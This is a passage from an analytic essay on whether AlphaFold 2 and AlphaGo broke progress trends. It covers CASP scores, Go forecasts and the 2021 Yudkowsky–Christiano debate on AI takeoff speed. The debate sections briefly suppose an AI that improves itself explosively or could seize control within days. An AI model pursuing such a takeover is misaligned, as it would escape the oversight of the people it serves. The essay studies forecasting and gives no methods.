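| Academic pace, 2012–16, measured from 2016, so counting both AlphaFolds | 3.5 | 7 years |
| Whole period, 2002–18 | 1.7 | 13 years |

These figures are rough because only the scores of about 60 and 85 come directly from CASP's record, and AlQuraishi averages over hard targets slightly differently. The ranking of the four results is more reliable than their exact size.

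The 13-year figure is the least persuasive. By 2016 the field had clearly left its flat period, for reasons researchers understood, and nobody forecasting in 2018 would have expected the stagnation to return. The two-year figure understates the jump if the question is whether DeepMind broke the trend, because DeepMind's own work helped to set the rate. Five to seven years is the fairest range, which makes AlphaFold 2 a clear break in the trend but not a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' ten-year standard.

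However, GDT_TS may understate the advance, because the last points are the hardest to gain and the scale has little room above 90. In 2018 AlQuraishi expected it to take another ten years for most predictions to score above 90. He also expected a median backbone error of 4 ångströms by 2022 and did not expect 1.6 before the end of the decade, but AlphaFold 2 achieved 1.6 in 2020. By his forecasts, it was eight to ten years early on fine detail. These are one expert's forecasts rather than a measured trend, but he knew the record unusually well, and he had been more optimistic about the overall arrangement than about the details.

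He had also warned in 2018 that average scores from different rounds are hard to compare, because the hard targets in one round may be easier than those in another. An easy set of targets could therefore have produced a false jump in 2020. The organisers checked and found that the 2020 targets were harder than those of the previous few rounds, so correcting for difficulty makes the jump larger, if anything.

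### The curve without DeepMind

Other groups also improved considerably in 2020. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that these groups surpassed the first AlphaFold, and that automatic servers, some of them open to anyone, performed about as well as the best entries of 2018. AlQuraishi thought the runner-up's accuracy roughly fit his forecast of a 4-ångström error by 2022.

Without AlphaFold 2, then, the curve would have kept rising at about the expected rate. This rules out some explanations of the jump. All the groups could use the growing public databases of sequences and structures, and all had access to faster chips than in 2018. If these had caused the jump, the runner-up would have jumped too. DeepMind helped build one very large sequence database, but it was public and several other teams used it. AlphaFold 2 used this database and a second one, both drawn largely from microbes in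 the environment. Removing the first lowered its score by only 0.4 points, while removing both lowered it by 6.1. The system therefore needed plenty of this kind of data, but the second database alone provided most of the benefit.

Many of the runners-up had adopted ideas from the first AlphaFold, so their results don't show what would have happened if DeepMind had never entered. The first AlphaFold had itself drawn heavily on academic work. In 2018 AlQuraishi judged that the groups of Xu and Yang Zhang together had what they needed to build a system that might have rivalled it. Zhang had the better software for assembling a shape and Xu had the better predictions of distance, but they were competitors and worked separately. Without DeepMind, somebody would probably have combined the two by 2020, but nobody appears to have been that close to matching AlphaFold 2.

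### A hundred groups and one company

Measured by number of researchers, protein structure prediction was not the neglected field that Christiano's small-investment explanation requires. Ninety-seven research groups from 19 countries entered CASP in 2020, and most were academic. AlQuraishi estimated that the academics working on the problem in 2018 numbered in the low hundreds, and that DeepMind's team had about ten people. He also contrasted the problem with Go, calling protein folding a central problem of biochemistry.

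DeepMind's team grew after that. The main AlphaFold 2 paper has 34 authors, including David Silver from the AlphaGo team. But 34 people are a small addition to a field of hundreds. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the other entrants' combined staff and computing power probably far exceeded DeepMind's.

The training run was not especially large either. DeepMind trained the network for about 11 days on 64 of its TPU chips (128 cores), each of which can perform roughly 120 trillion operations a second. By OpenAI's estimation method, the run took about 30 petaflop/s-days, compared with around 1,700 for AlphaGo Zero. The whole project used several times as much computing, since DeepMind trained five models for the contest, after an earlier one that supplied extra training examples, and must have run many experiments that failed. AlQuraishi called it a lot of computing by academic standards,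 but not surprising for the problem. Kryshtafovych and colleagues were unsure whether it was out of reach for a university group.

So total effort was large before the jump and didn't rise suddenly with it, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation. There are also three points in the explanation's favor.

One reason academic groups fell behind DeepMind is that their effort was scattered. A typical group was much smaller than DeepMind's, and students and junior researchers left every few years, taking their skills with them. AlQuraishi noted that university laboratories had almost no professional software engineers. At DeepMind, experienced people worked full time on a single goal, and its summary of the method submitted to CASP listed 18 joint first authors. Academics seldom share credit like that, because their careers depend on individual results.

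Groups also kept their discoveries to themselves until each round of CASP was over. AlQuraishi argued that they therefore learned from each other's work only once every two years, while DeepMind's researchers could share results with one another continually. This weakens the gradualist case for smooth progress in crowded fields, because groups can't build on each other's small gains while those gains are secret.

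Finally, few large companies were competing. AlQuraishi harshly criticized the pharmaceutical industry, which had the most to gain but, as far as he could tell, had spent virtually nothing on methods for predicting structures. Protein prediction therefore had many research groups but lacked the funding expected of such a crowded field.

The small-investment explanation still works if it refers to the largest single effort instead of the total. That change is reasonable, since a hundred groups of five may be unable to build what one group of thirty can, but it makes the explanation harder to test. Before 2018, an observer who counted researchers, papers or contest entries would have concluded that the field was crowded and expected smooth progress. Nobody has added up what governments and universities spent on structure prediction, so budgets can't be compared either.

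Expertise from outside the field probably mattered as much as money. By the late 2010s, machine learning had become the hard part of protein structure prediction, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe DeepMind's skill in it as unparalleled. Technology companies had already invested heavily in machine learning for other purposes, so the jump in protein prediction came partly from investment that would not be counted as spending on protein research.

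### How fast others followed

DeepMind described AlphaFold 2 only in outline at the CASP14 conference in late 2020. AlQuraishi complained that the talk contained almost no detail, whereas many groups could reproduce DeepMind's 2018 results from its two talks that year. Baker's group still published RoseTTAFold in July 2021, the same month that DeepMind published its full paper and code. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe RoseTTAFold's accuracy as similar to AlphaFold 2's. An academic laboratory had therefore largely closed a gap of several years in about eight months, working mostly from hints.

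Other groups had also passed the first AlphaFold by the next CASP round, although DeepMind took many months to publish the details and released no code before then. Knowing that a result is possible, and roughly how it was achieved, seems to save competitors much of the work. OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2 that AlQuraishi's group helped to lead, came out in 2022 and included the training code, which DeepMind had not released.

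AlphaFold 2 was five to seven years ahead of the old trend but less than a year ahead of other groups. In Go, too, the lead over other groups was much shorter than the lead over the trend.

### What biologists could do with it

Accurate predictions can help structural biologists even before they replace any experiments. X-ray crystallography records only part of the information needed to work out a structure, and researchers often supply the rest by starting from a similar shape, a technique called molecular replacement. A starting shape that is slightly wrong may be useless. Laboratories used CASP14 predictions to solve three difficult crystal structures that were among the contest's targets. A later study tested other targets and found that the models for all but two were good enough for molecular replacement. In another case, a prediction revealed a mistake in an experimental structure.

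AlphaFold 2's speed also mattered. During CASP14, DeepMind used between 5 and 40 graphics chips for hours or days on each protein. By the time it published the code, it had found that most of this computation was unnecessary, and one chip could model a 384-residue protein in about a minute. *For decades, working out the shape of a single protein could cost* (Moran, 2026) reports that this made it practical to predict structures in bulk, first for nearly all human proteins and eventually for about 200 million in total. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction.

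AlphaFold 2's jump in accuracy has been slower to affect medicine, because most of the process of turning a protein structure into a treatment stayed the same. AlQuraishi predicted in 2020 that AlphaFold 2 would not transform drug discovery in the short term. Most of the cost of a drug comes in later stages, such as finding out what it does in the body. Chemists also usually need to know the shape of a protein with the drug attached, and in finer detail than AlphaFold 2 could provide.

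CASP's organisers declared the problem solved for single proteins, and AlQuraishi agreed, with several exceptions. AlphaFold 2 predicts one finished shape, so it doesn't show how the chain folds and may miss the other shapes that a flexible protein can take. It is much less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives and those whose shape depends on other proteins. Predictions of how proteins fit together had improved only slightly by 2020.

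### CASP since 2020

CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2026) describes a second enormous jump in 2022, this time in predictions of protein complexes, which came mainly from AlphaFold 2 and methods built around it. Results in 2024 suggested a plateau.

*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found only subtle progress on single proteins between 2022 and 2024. There was little room left to improve, since the best prediction for every target had the right overall fold. Most groups used AlphaFold 2, nearly half used its successor AlphaFold 3, and no group did far better than the rest. Groups gained accuracy by finding more related sequences, choosing which stretch of the protein to model, and generating many candidates, but many still had trouble choosing the best candidate. The programs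 also tended to miss how a protein's shape changed when an experimenter shortened it.

The 2026 CASP round concentrated on problems that deep learning still handles badly, including antibodies bound to their targets, small drug-like molecules bound to proteins, and RNA. For RNA, the organisers say neural networks are usually no better than older methods. CASP presented the results in Rome at the end of November. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and complexes, according to Mao and Yang (2026) in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their answers.

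DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team in 2026. Randolph writes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the system had largely accomplished its task and that outside researchers were already continuing the work. ESMFold2, an open-source successor, has produced an atlas that greatly enlarges the collection of predicted structures, according to *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026). In December, *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that even general-purpose coding agents can now predict structures reasonably well if they can consult databases of sequences and known structures, though their accuracy drops sharply without those databases.

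## Did forecasters see the results coming?

In 2021, Yudkowsky argued against gradualism partly by pointing to what people had expected. He said anyone can call AlphaGo normal in hindsight, but he didn't recall the AI field announcing a year beforehand that Go programs were about to beat professional players. Christiano thought AlphaGo had been quite easy to see coming. Enough people wrote down forecasts about Go that we can check both claims.

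### Four years or ten?

As early as August 2008, a forecaster could have extrapolated the old trend to about 2017. That month the program MoGo, running on 800 processor cores, beat the 8-dan professional Myungwan Kim, who had given it a nine-stone handicap. Boylston Chess Club's *Computer beats pro at US Go Congress* (2008) reprints an account by Bob Hearn, who was in the audience. Most people there were shocked, and Hearn thought humans might not remain superior for much longer. One game is thin evidence, but at a stone a year, programs would have closed a nine-stone gap in 2017, the year AlphaGo beat Ke Jie.

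Other people judged computer Go by the last program they had played. John Tromp, an amateur of about 1 dan, had bet $1,000 that no program would beat him before 2011. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that he beat Many Faces of Go 4–0 in 2010 and lost 3–1 to Zen in January 2012. Zen had already won the Computer Go Olympiad in 2009, so the 2010 match probably hadn't tested the best program available, which may make the change look more sudden than it was.

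Forecasts of when programs would overtake the best human players varied widely:

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | Superhuman play in four years | 2015 |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | World champion beaten in about a decade | about 2024 |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | About ten years | about 2024 |
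| 2015 | Michael Bowling, who led work that essentially solved a form of poker | Superhuman play in five years at most | 2020 or earlier |

Yamashita extrapolated the trend and was only a year or two early. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also started from a trend, one dan a year, and forecast a decade. Ten years at that rate would be ten ranks, but on Wedd's scale a 6-dan program was only three stones below a 9-dan professional. Unless Bostrom expected progress to slow near the top, he had the rate right but overestimated the gap. His forecast is better evidence that the gap was easy to misjudge than that AlphaGo was an impressive discontinuity, which a commenter on the 2021 conversations quoted it to prove.

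The disagreement between Yamashita and Bostrom supports one of Yudkowsky's complaints. Two careful people looked at roughly the same trend and got dates nine years apart, so the trend alone wasn't enough to predict AlphaGo in 2016. Yamashita's accuracy was also partly luck, because progress slowed after 2011. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, thinks Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated his forecast in early 2015.

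Brundage objected to the claim that experts had put the milestone ten years away. Nobody had surveyed them rigorously, and he thought people were picking out the pessimists. He had asked Bowling for a forecast at a conference in 2015. He also passed on a report from Alex Champandard, who worked on AI for games, that a gathering of specialists about a year before had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. The specialists were giving the small-investment explanation before the jump, but the evidence would be stronger if somebody had published it then. Brundage wrote it down a month after DeepMind's announcement, and he had himself argued that Coulom was too pessimistic.

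There were public hints too. When Clark and Storkey's network beat an older program in 86% of games without search, MIT Technology Review ran a December 2014 headline saying neural networks looked set to thrash the best human players. The Chessprogramming wiki lists the article among its references.

### Three months of secrecy

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, but DeepMind did not announce the result until 27 January 2016. Fan Hui told Nature, in an interview that Scientific American republished, that he had expected to win.

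The best record of how the news changed people's minds is a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015). It opened on 22 December 2015 and closed on 1 March 2016, when the combined forecast from 131 people was 90%. Scott Alexander writes in *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021) that the forecast was 30% before the Fan Hui match. He must mean before the result was announced, because the match took place two months before the question opened. The odds in favour rose 21-fold, from 3:7 to 9:1.

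So people were surprised, but a 30% chance is very different from "not for another decade", especially as the question covered only 2016. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance to every year would have put the chance of a program beating a professional at 51% within two years and 83% within five. This is close to Bowling's view, although he was talking about superhuman play, which is harder than beating one professional.

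The forecasters also didn't know the most important fact, that a much larger team at DeepMind had built a stronger program than Facebook's public one, and that it had already beaten a professional. They based their 30% estimate on the programs they knew about.

### Did superforecasters give AlphaGo 20%?

DeepMind's effort was widely known by the time AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016. Yudkowsky recalled in 2021 that "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning. He hadn't disagreed at the time, although he grew nervous as the match approached and advised a friend to buy their way out of a bet on it.

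After the conversation was published, a commenter checked the figure and said it was false. On 8 March, the day before the first game, forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and those on Metaculus gave it 64%. Both forecasts had been fairly stable for weeks. Another reader concluded that if the forecasters had been right and Yudkowsky wrong, people should trust forecasters a little more and him a little less.

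Yudkowsky replied that both sites were open to anyone, but he remembered a figure specifically for superforecasters. He said he would be surprised if his memory were that bad, because he had bet his own money on the match. He linked to a discussion on Good Judgment Open as an example, but acknowledged that his memory of reading it might be false.

In that discussion, a superforecaster gave AlphaGo a 10% chance of beating Lee, later lowered it to 5%, and ranked this among his most confident forecasts. He reasoned that Fan Hui would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, yet had won two informal games against AlphaGo. Chess programs had needed nine years to go from beating an International Master to beating Garry Kasparov, and AlphaGo had five months between its matches against Fan and Lee. He also relied on commentary by Myungwan Kim, the professional who had lost to MoGo in 2008. Kim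 thought AlphaGo still had typical weaknesses of Go programs and would stop improving if it played mostly against itself.

Another user argued that DeepMind would hardly have chosen the date and offered a $1 million prize if it had only a 5% chance of winning. The superforecaster didn't want to read too much into that, but he warned the other user not to copy him because his recent forecasts had been awful.

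One person's 5% forecast doesn't establish that superforecasters as a group were at 20%, and nobody in the exchange gave a figure for the group. The commenter accepted that Yudkowsky might have meant a subset of forecasters. Others wondered whether he was remembering the low Metaculus forecast from before the Fan Hui announcement, but he described being nervous in the last days before the Lee match, weeks after that announcement. A user on Good Judgment Open noted that the question might have resolved as "no" if Lee had declined to play, so any low forecasts before the match was confirmed in early February may also partly reflect doubt that it would happen. The 20% figure remains unconfirmed, and the public forecasts contradict it as a description of what most forecasters thought.

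### Why 5% was wrong

The superforecaster's starting point was sound. Brundage put Lee's rating at around 3,500, and DeepMind had rated the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui at 3,140. With a gap of 360 points,

> AlphaGo's expected score per game = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(360/400)) = 11%
>
> chance of winning at least three games out of five = about 1%

The superforecaster said his forecast would have been about 1% if he had ignored any improvement since October. His mistake was to expect little improvement. DeepMind later rated the version that played Lee at 3,739, a gain of about 600 points in five months, or three years of progress at Christiano's earlier rate of 200 points a year. Self-play may have inflated the gain, but this surprise did come from unusually fast progress.

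Brundage did better by using a crude model. Before the match, he extended DeepMind's graph of playing strength against hardware to allow for about five minutes of thinking per move, instead of the two seconds in DeepMind's tests. The line reached roughly Lee's level. He also expected better algorithms, took account of Hassabis's apparent confidence, and concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning. His extrapolation was generous because it assumed that extra hardware would keep adding strength at the same rate. In DeepMind's test, the largest cluster was only 28 points stronger than the one that beat Fan Hui. But he stated this assumption, and his conclusion was right.

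Brundage was not an exceptional forecaster in general. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he calculated his own Brier score as 0.22. This is the average squared error of a set of probabilities, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. His forecasts were most accurate on topics he knew well and where he could extend a numerical trend.

After AlphaGo won the first two games against Lee, opinion shifted sharply in its favor. Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* had a forecast of 25%, equivalent to about a 9% chance for Lee in each game. He won the fourth. By May 2017, when AlphaGo was about to play Ke Jie and a team of Chinese professionals, few people still doubted AlphaGo. In pookpooi's forum poll, *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China*, 46 of 53 voters correctly expected it to win both matches.

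### What Yudkowsky and Christiano had predicted

AlphaGo also surprised Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2017 that he would not have predicted it and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. That progress was faster than he expected favoured his side of the debate with Hanson, but his view of AI hadn't given him a better forecast of Go. He told Christiano in 2021 that he could not have said in 2015 that Go would be the field to break its trend.

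He had, however, told people privately before DeepMind's announcement that a neural network playing Go far above trend would be a warning sign. On the day of the announcement, he wrote on Facebook that the result was a sign that little time might be left before very powerful AI. He had not seen Deep Blue or self-driving cars as such a sign.

In the same post he described AlphaGo as at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go and attributed this to DeepMind. But DeepMind had said AlphaGo was a decade ahead of what people expected, not ahead of the trend.

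Christiano didn't produce a recorded forecast either. He said AlphaGo was easy to see coming after a late-2014 paper on predicting human Go moves by a team that included Silver and Huang, and that people had discussed this extensively at the time. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano had told him then that AlphaGo would win because it was on trend. Christiano offered to search his old comments for mentions of Go, but the conversation moved on without a result. Yudkowsky said a real prediction would have been impressive and made him think AI was more regular than it had seemed to him.

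The data Christiano used, including a 2014 graph he had shared, predate AlphaGo, but that doesn't show he would have made the right forecast from them beforehand.

### When surprise is evidence of a jump

How much a surprise reveals about a trend depends on how often the same people would have been surprised anyway. In odds,

> odds of a jump after the surprise = odds before it × (chance of surprise if there was a jump ÷ chance of surprise if there wasn't)

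Suppose forecasters are surprised by 90% of jumps. If they follow the trend closely and only 10% of on-trend results surprise them, their surprise multiplies the odds of a jump by nine. If they rarely look at the trend and 60% of on-trend results surprise them, their surprise multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

The reaction in January 2016 is closer to the second case. Many people had no clear idea how far programs were behind champions, and hardly anyone outside DeepMind knew how much work the company had done. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that most of his shock came from the Fan Hui result and relatively little from the win over Lee.

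One commenter who had followed the research closely was still surprised. They remembered that the method had looked predictable, and that the main surprise was Google paying to scale it up so early. Even after the announcement, they bet that Lee would win the match and lost.

People's surprise didn't match the size of the jumps, so it is a poor measure of progress. Christiano estimated that AlphaGo Zero was about ten years ahead of trend, much further ahead than the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero might be the larger accomplishment, but it shocked him less because the first AlphaGo had prepared him for it.

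Forecasters have also been badly wrong about AI when the earlier scores were public. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports on a contest to predict results on AI tests, in which first-year progress far exceeded what most forecasters had considered likely. Experts the author spoke to had underestimated it too. Such errors could mean that progress jumped or that the forecasters were too cautious, and we can tell which only by looking at the scores themselves.

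AlphaFold 2 was a more informative surprise than AlphaGo. AlQuraishi knew the CASP record well, had already seen DeepMind win a round, and published his extrapolation two years in advance, but the result still came earlier than he expected.

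## How did each side use these systems in the 2021 conversations?

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 in online chats between September and November 2021. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, published the logs almost unedited, as part of a longer series. These are the exchanges that matter here:

- **14–15 September:** Yudkowsky comments on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and the two debate it.
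- **20–24 September:** Cotra joins them, and they discuss Go ratings, the history of technology and possible bets. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, has a separate conversation with Yudkowsky.
- **3–5 and 26–27 November:** They argue over a new game-playing program called EfficientZero.

### Nineteen insights out of twenty

On 14 September, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Christiano's essay, and Yudkowsky rejected its claim that a slightly worse predecessor of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world. He wrote that a program may contain 19 of the 20 insights behind its successor without having 95% of its ability. His example was AlphaGo, which broke the trend in Go even though nearly everything in it, down to matrix multiplication, was standard technology. He accepted that people could find technical precursors to AlphaGo, but he didn't think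 their playing strength would form a smooth line on a graph.

The history of Go programs partly supports his view. Facebook's program had most of AlphaGo's ideas but was several stones weaker on similar hardware, so a few new ideas made a large difference. But weaker neural-network programs came before AlphaGo, and the version that beat Fan Hui was only two to five years ahead of the trend.

Yudkowsky also had to connect an AI's ability to its effects on the world. Go doesn't help with this step, because neither strong nor weak Go programs had much effect on the economy. He used AlphaFold instead. He wrote that the first version foreshadowed the second, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. He added that neither had much effect outside the laboratory, because a new medicine spends most of its time waiting for approval. He expects such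 delays to hold back every AI until one is powerful enough to get around them.

AlphaFold 2 crossed a threshold of usefulness to biologists, but it is a poor example of a sudden change in the world because its effects on medicine have come slowly. Yudkowsky can explain why, but he needs other evidence that a future AI will not be slowed in the same way.

Yudkowsky also named AlphaFold 2 when Christiano asked for historical cases of a "secret sauce", a missing ingredient that suddenly makes a technology work. He said DeepMind had combined many existing pieces from around the field, and that it alone knew how to build something so complicated without an example to copy. Baker's group built RoseTTAFold about eight months later, so DeepMind's special ability was only to do it first. That might be enough for Yudkowsky's purposes, because an AI that could seize control in days would not need an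 eight-month lead.

Finally, he used the systems to criticize readers convinced by arguments like the essay's. He wrote that they were the same people who accepted Hanson's arguments in 2008 and were then caught unprepared by AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He thought AlphaFold 2 had refuted Hanson's expectation that somebody else would always have a precursor 90% as good.

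This is a reasonable criticism of anyone who expected close competition in every field, but it is weak evidence against Christiano, who expects it only where many people are trying hard. AlphaGo had surprised Yudkowsky too, so the surprise doesn't favour his way of forecasting over theirs.

### From one programmer to a large laboratory

Christiano joined the chat that evening and said Yudkowsky was greatly overestimating how sharply AlphaZero had broken the trend, though a week later he raised his own estimate of the break to about ten years. He proposed measuring progress in Go by how Elo ratings rose with time or with research spending. He guessed that the result would look "completely fine", but admitted he didn't know in much detail what had happened.

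Yudkowsky then said he thought Christiano was arguing that even if Go improved suddenly because DeepMind suddenly spent much more on it, the same could not happen with world-changing AI, because by then competing companies would already be spending all they could afford. Christiano agreed, but treated the future spending as a separate prediction, as Shah later did. Christiano put current spending at perhaps $1 billion a year and expected it to grow until the supply of skilled workers became the main limit.

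Later that night, he said that a jump like AlphaGo's happens when a large laboratory takes over the record from an individual programmer, and that it is worth a few years of progress. He thought an industry could make such jumps unlikely without investing trillions of dollars. But his argument relied on spending rising smoothly as well as being large, and he said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending ever rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

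This explanation fits the staffing of Go programs before and after DeepMind's arrival. Christiano lacked a rule for turning extra effort into extra progress. He called that rule the key input for predicting AlphaGo Zero, but thought most reasonable versions would be roughly right.

They can give very different answers, however. Suppose a laboratory puts ten times the usual staff on a problem for two years:

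> progress proportional to staff: 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, or 18 years ahead of trend
>
> progress proportional to the square root of staff: 3.2 × 2 = 6.3 years of progress, or about 4 years ahead

Someone who can choose between these rules after seeing the result can explain either a modest jump or an enormous one. The staffing figures therefore support Christiano's claim that a jump in Go was likely, but they don't show that he could have predicted its size.

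### What was AlphaFold 2 worth?

Christiano asked Yudkowsky for precedents in which a strange prototype went straight from doing nothing to having a large impact. Yudkowsky asked whether AlphaFold 2 counted. Christiano replied that he had no idea what it was good for or how many people had worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was pretty small.

He offered a test instead. He would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost. He would not be surprised by a result worth much less than the cost, or even ten times the cost if somebody had picked the case because it worked out well. By this test, a $50 million project that produced $500 million in value would be unremarkable, but one that produced $50 billion would be surprising.

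The test checks whether investors find valuable research early, as Christiano assumes in his argument. A graph of Elo ratings or CASP scores can't show whether they do.

Neither man tried to apply it to AlphaFold 2, and doing so would be difficult. The cost could include only DeepMind's staff and computers, or also the decades of public research and the free databases that DeepMind relied on. The value is just as uncertain. DeepMind gave its code and predictions away, so sales would be a poor measure of it. A fair calculation would also have to include the cost of projects that failed.

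Even without figures, the test creates some difficulty for Christiano. If AlphaFold 2 turns out to be worth vastly more than it cost, the pharmaceutical companies that AlQuraishi criticised for neglecting such methods missed a bargain for years, and Christiano can't be so confident that investors will find the path to powerful AI. If it is worth little, he can say that it is not evidence about economically important technology.

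His guess that the value was small put AlphaFold 2 in the second group, but he made it without knowing the field. The guess doesn't answer Yudkowsky's example, since AlphaFold 2 came from a field with many competing teams.

### The centre of an industry or a neglected corner?

Yudkowsky, trying to state Christiano's view precisely, suggested that it rules out a world-ending AI unless an earlier prototype, with 90% of the same technology, had already earned a trillion dollars. Christiano said he had no strong opinion about how much technology the two would share, but claimed that earlier systems could do practically the same thing. In his view, an AI able to improve itself explosively in one day would come years after an AI able to do it in a month, so the slower one would take off first.

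The argument about 19 insights therefore doesn't address much of Christiano's claim, because Yudkowsky was comparing the parts of two systems while Christiano was comparing what the systems could do. AlphaGo is relevant to that claim only because earlier programs also played much worse.

Yudkowsky next asked whether the decisive AI must come from the middle of a group of technologies that already earn trillions of dollars and attract trillions in investment. He asked whether it could instead come from the outskirts, where somebody might invest $1 billion before anyone else had invested $100 million. Christiano expected it to come from the middle, although he thought they could define this more precisely. This is their main disagreement.

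Yudkowsky answered that inventors often build unprecedented prototypes inside large fields, but away from the part where everybody is competing. People were spending heavily on transport before the Wright brothers flew, and on weapons before the atomic bomb. Likewise, companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but nobody else had a team of about 15 people using a large company's computers to build a system like it.

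Later on 15 September, Yudkowsky described this using the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something that people could find out but few know. He said Christiano was assuming that no secrets would remain on the way to powerful AI, because every profitable line of research would already have several investors. Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen, and said AI would then resemble an industry like chipmaking. But he noted that even in chipmaking, the Taiwanese company TSMC had an advantage its rivals lacked. He wanted Christiano to argue for such a world rather than treat it as the default.

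AlphaGo shows that heavy spending across a broad field won't prevent a jump in one part of it. Christiano can accept this, since he predicts jumps in neglected areas. But AlphaGo doesn't show that the decisive AI will come from such an area. Few people worked on Go partly because so little money depended on it, and a technology that could run the economy would attract more interest. How much more, and how early, depends on whether investors can recognise it, and results in Go can't settle that. Whether AlphaGo came from a neglected field also depends on how broadly one defines the field, since Go was a tiny part of the huge software industry.

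### Innovation or industry

When the conversation resumed on 20 September, Christiano told Yudkowsky that DeepMind could make so much progress in Go because investment in it had been low. He said that to apply the case to powerful AI, Yudkowsky would have to claim that few people will be working on AI that could give its owner a decisive advantage, not just that one group will have a cleverer idea.

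The next day, Yudkowsky gave them a useful way to describe their disagreement when he asked whether powerful AI would be more like an innovation or like a measure of performance across a whole industry. An innovation here is a new device or method that a small group gets to work, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane. An industry is many companies improving products year after year, as chipmakers do.

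Christiano accepted the distinction. He said that innovations rarely have a large impact at first, and that by the time they do, they have become industries with many people improving them. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, had to get much better before it mattered. He thought deep learning was already changing from an innovation into an industry. The image classifier AlexNet had been a sudden innovation, but new methods increasingly helped no more than making a model modestly larger.

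He also thought big jumps happened where few people worked, usually because the results were not very valuable, so the jumps people remember are often in unimportant fields. In translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, he saw a long slog.

The atomic bomb is the hardest case for this account, and Christiano called it the outer limit of what he found plausible. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that was practically outspending the rest of the world on weapons. He then corrected himself, saying that the United States accounted for only about 35% of world spending on munitions, and the project for a couple of percent. A small share of a very large industry's budget had therefore produced a bomb enormously more powerful than earlier ones. Christiano regards this as a rare exception, but Yudkowsky worries about exactly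 this pattern.

Christiano said it was unsurprising that AlphaGo, a prototype, had beaten the best players, because DeepMind had put far more engineering into it than anyone had put into an earlier Go program. He is probably right, but this means that a prototype can be strong if a rich company builds it. Innovations start small when their inventors have little money or the task is very hard. A leading AI laboratory with a new method would have money, though its task might still be very hard.

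Christiano also granted that if AI's ability to improve AI developed the way AlphaZero's play had, takeoff would be extremely fast. His argument therefore relied on important technologies developing differently from AlphaZero, not on AlphaZero having been slow.

In the follow-up conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger questioned this use of history. Some undiscovered algorithm might be able to reason like a human scientist without much computing power. Bensinger argued that whether it exists is a fact about the physical world, and that the modest impact of most inventions doesn't make it less likely. He is right that we can't learn from history which algorithms are possible, but history can help us judge whether people usually find a weaker version first.

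The writer Gwern Branwen later raised another objection, quoted in Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that calling AlphaGo a continuation of the trend conceals how the trend continued. Programs based on Monte Carlo search alone had stagnated, and in 2021 they were still far weaker than human champions. The trend continued because somebody found a new method, which was not guaranteed to happen. Alexander thought this was a good point but compatible with Christiano's position, since progress can be gradual overall even if each stage needs a discovery. Both are right, but Branwen's point should make people less confident about extending a trend when nobody knows what the next method will be.

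### Cotra's restatement

Cotra repeatedly tried to work out where Yudkowsky and Christiano differed. On 21 September she suggested that Yudkowsky might not expect the technology itself to be much jumpier than Christiano did. Yudkowsky had said that going from subhuman to superhuman AI might take two hours if the AI was improving itself, or a couple of years if progress was more like scaling up AlphaGo. Christiano expected roughly a couple of years and ruled out the short end of the range, while Yudkowsky ruled out none of it.

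Later that afternoon she described the disagreement as one about when researchers make the big discoveries. She said Christiano expected them to come early, while the products are still bad, and to be followed by a long period of scaling up and routine improvement that makes the products good. Because the improvement is routine, anyone who knows how effort has translated into progress can roughly predict it. Christiano said this sounded about right.

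She then gave Yudkowsky's objection as she understood it, which was that Christiano was looking at the wrong trend. Christiano was tracking hardware and software progress across the whole AI industry, but an upset could come from an area where only a few people worked. Yudkowsky replied more broadly that he thought this whole style of reasoning tended to fail, and would have failed badly for anyone using it to predict where human ancestors were heading. As an example from computing, he credited the roboticist Hans Moravec with correctly extending the graph of computing power, but not with correctly predicting what would follow from it.

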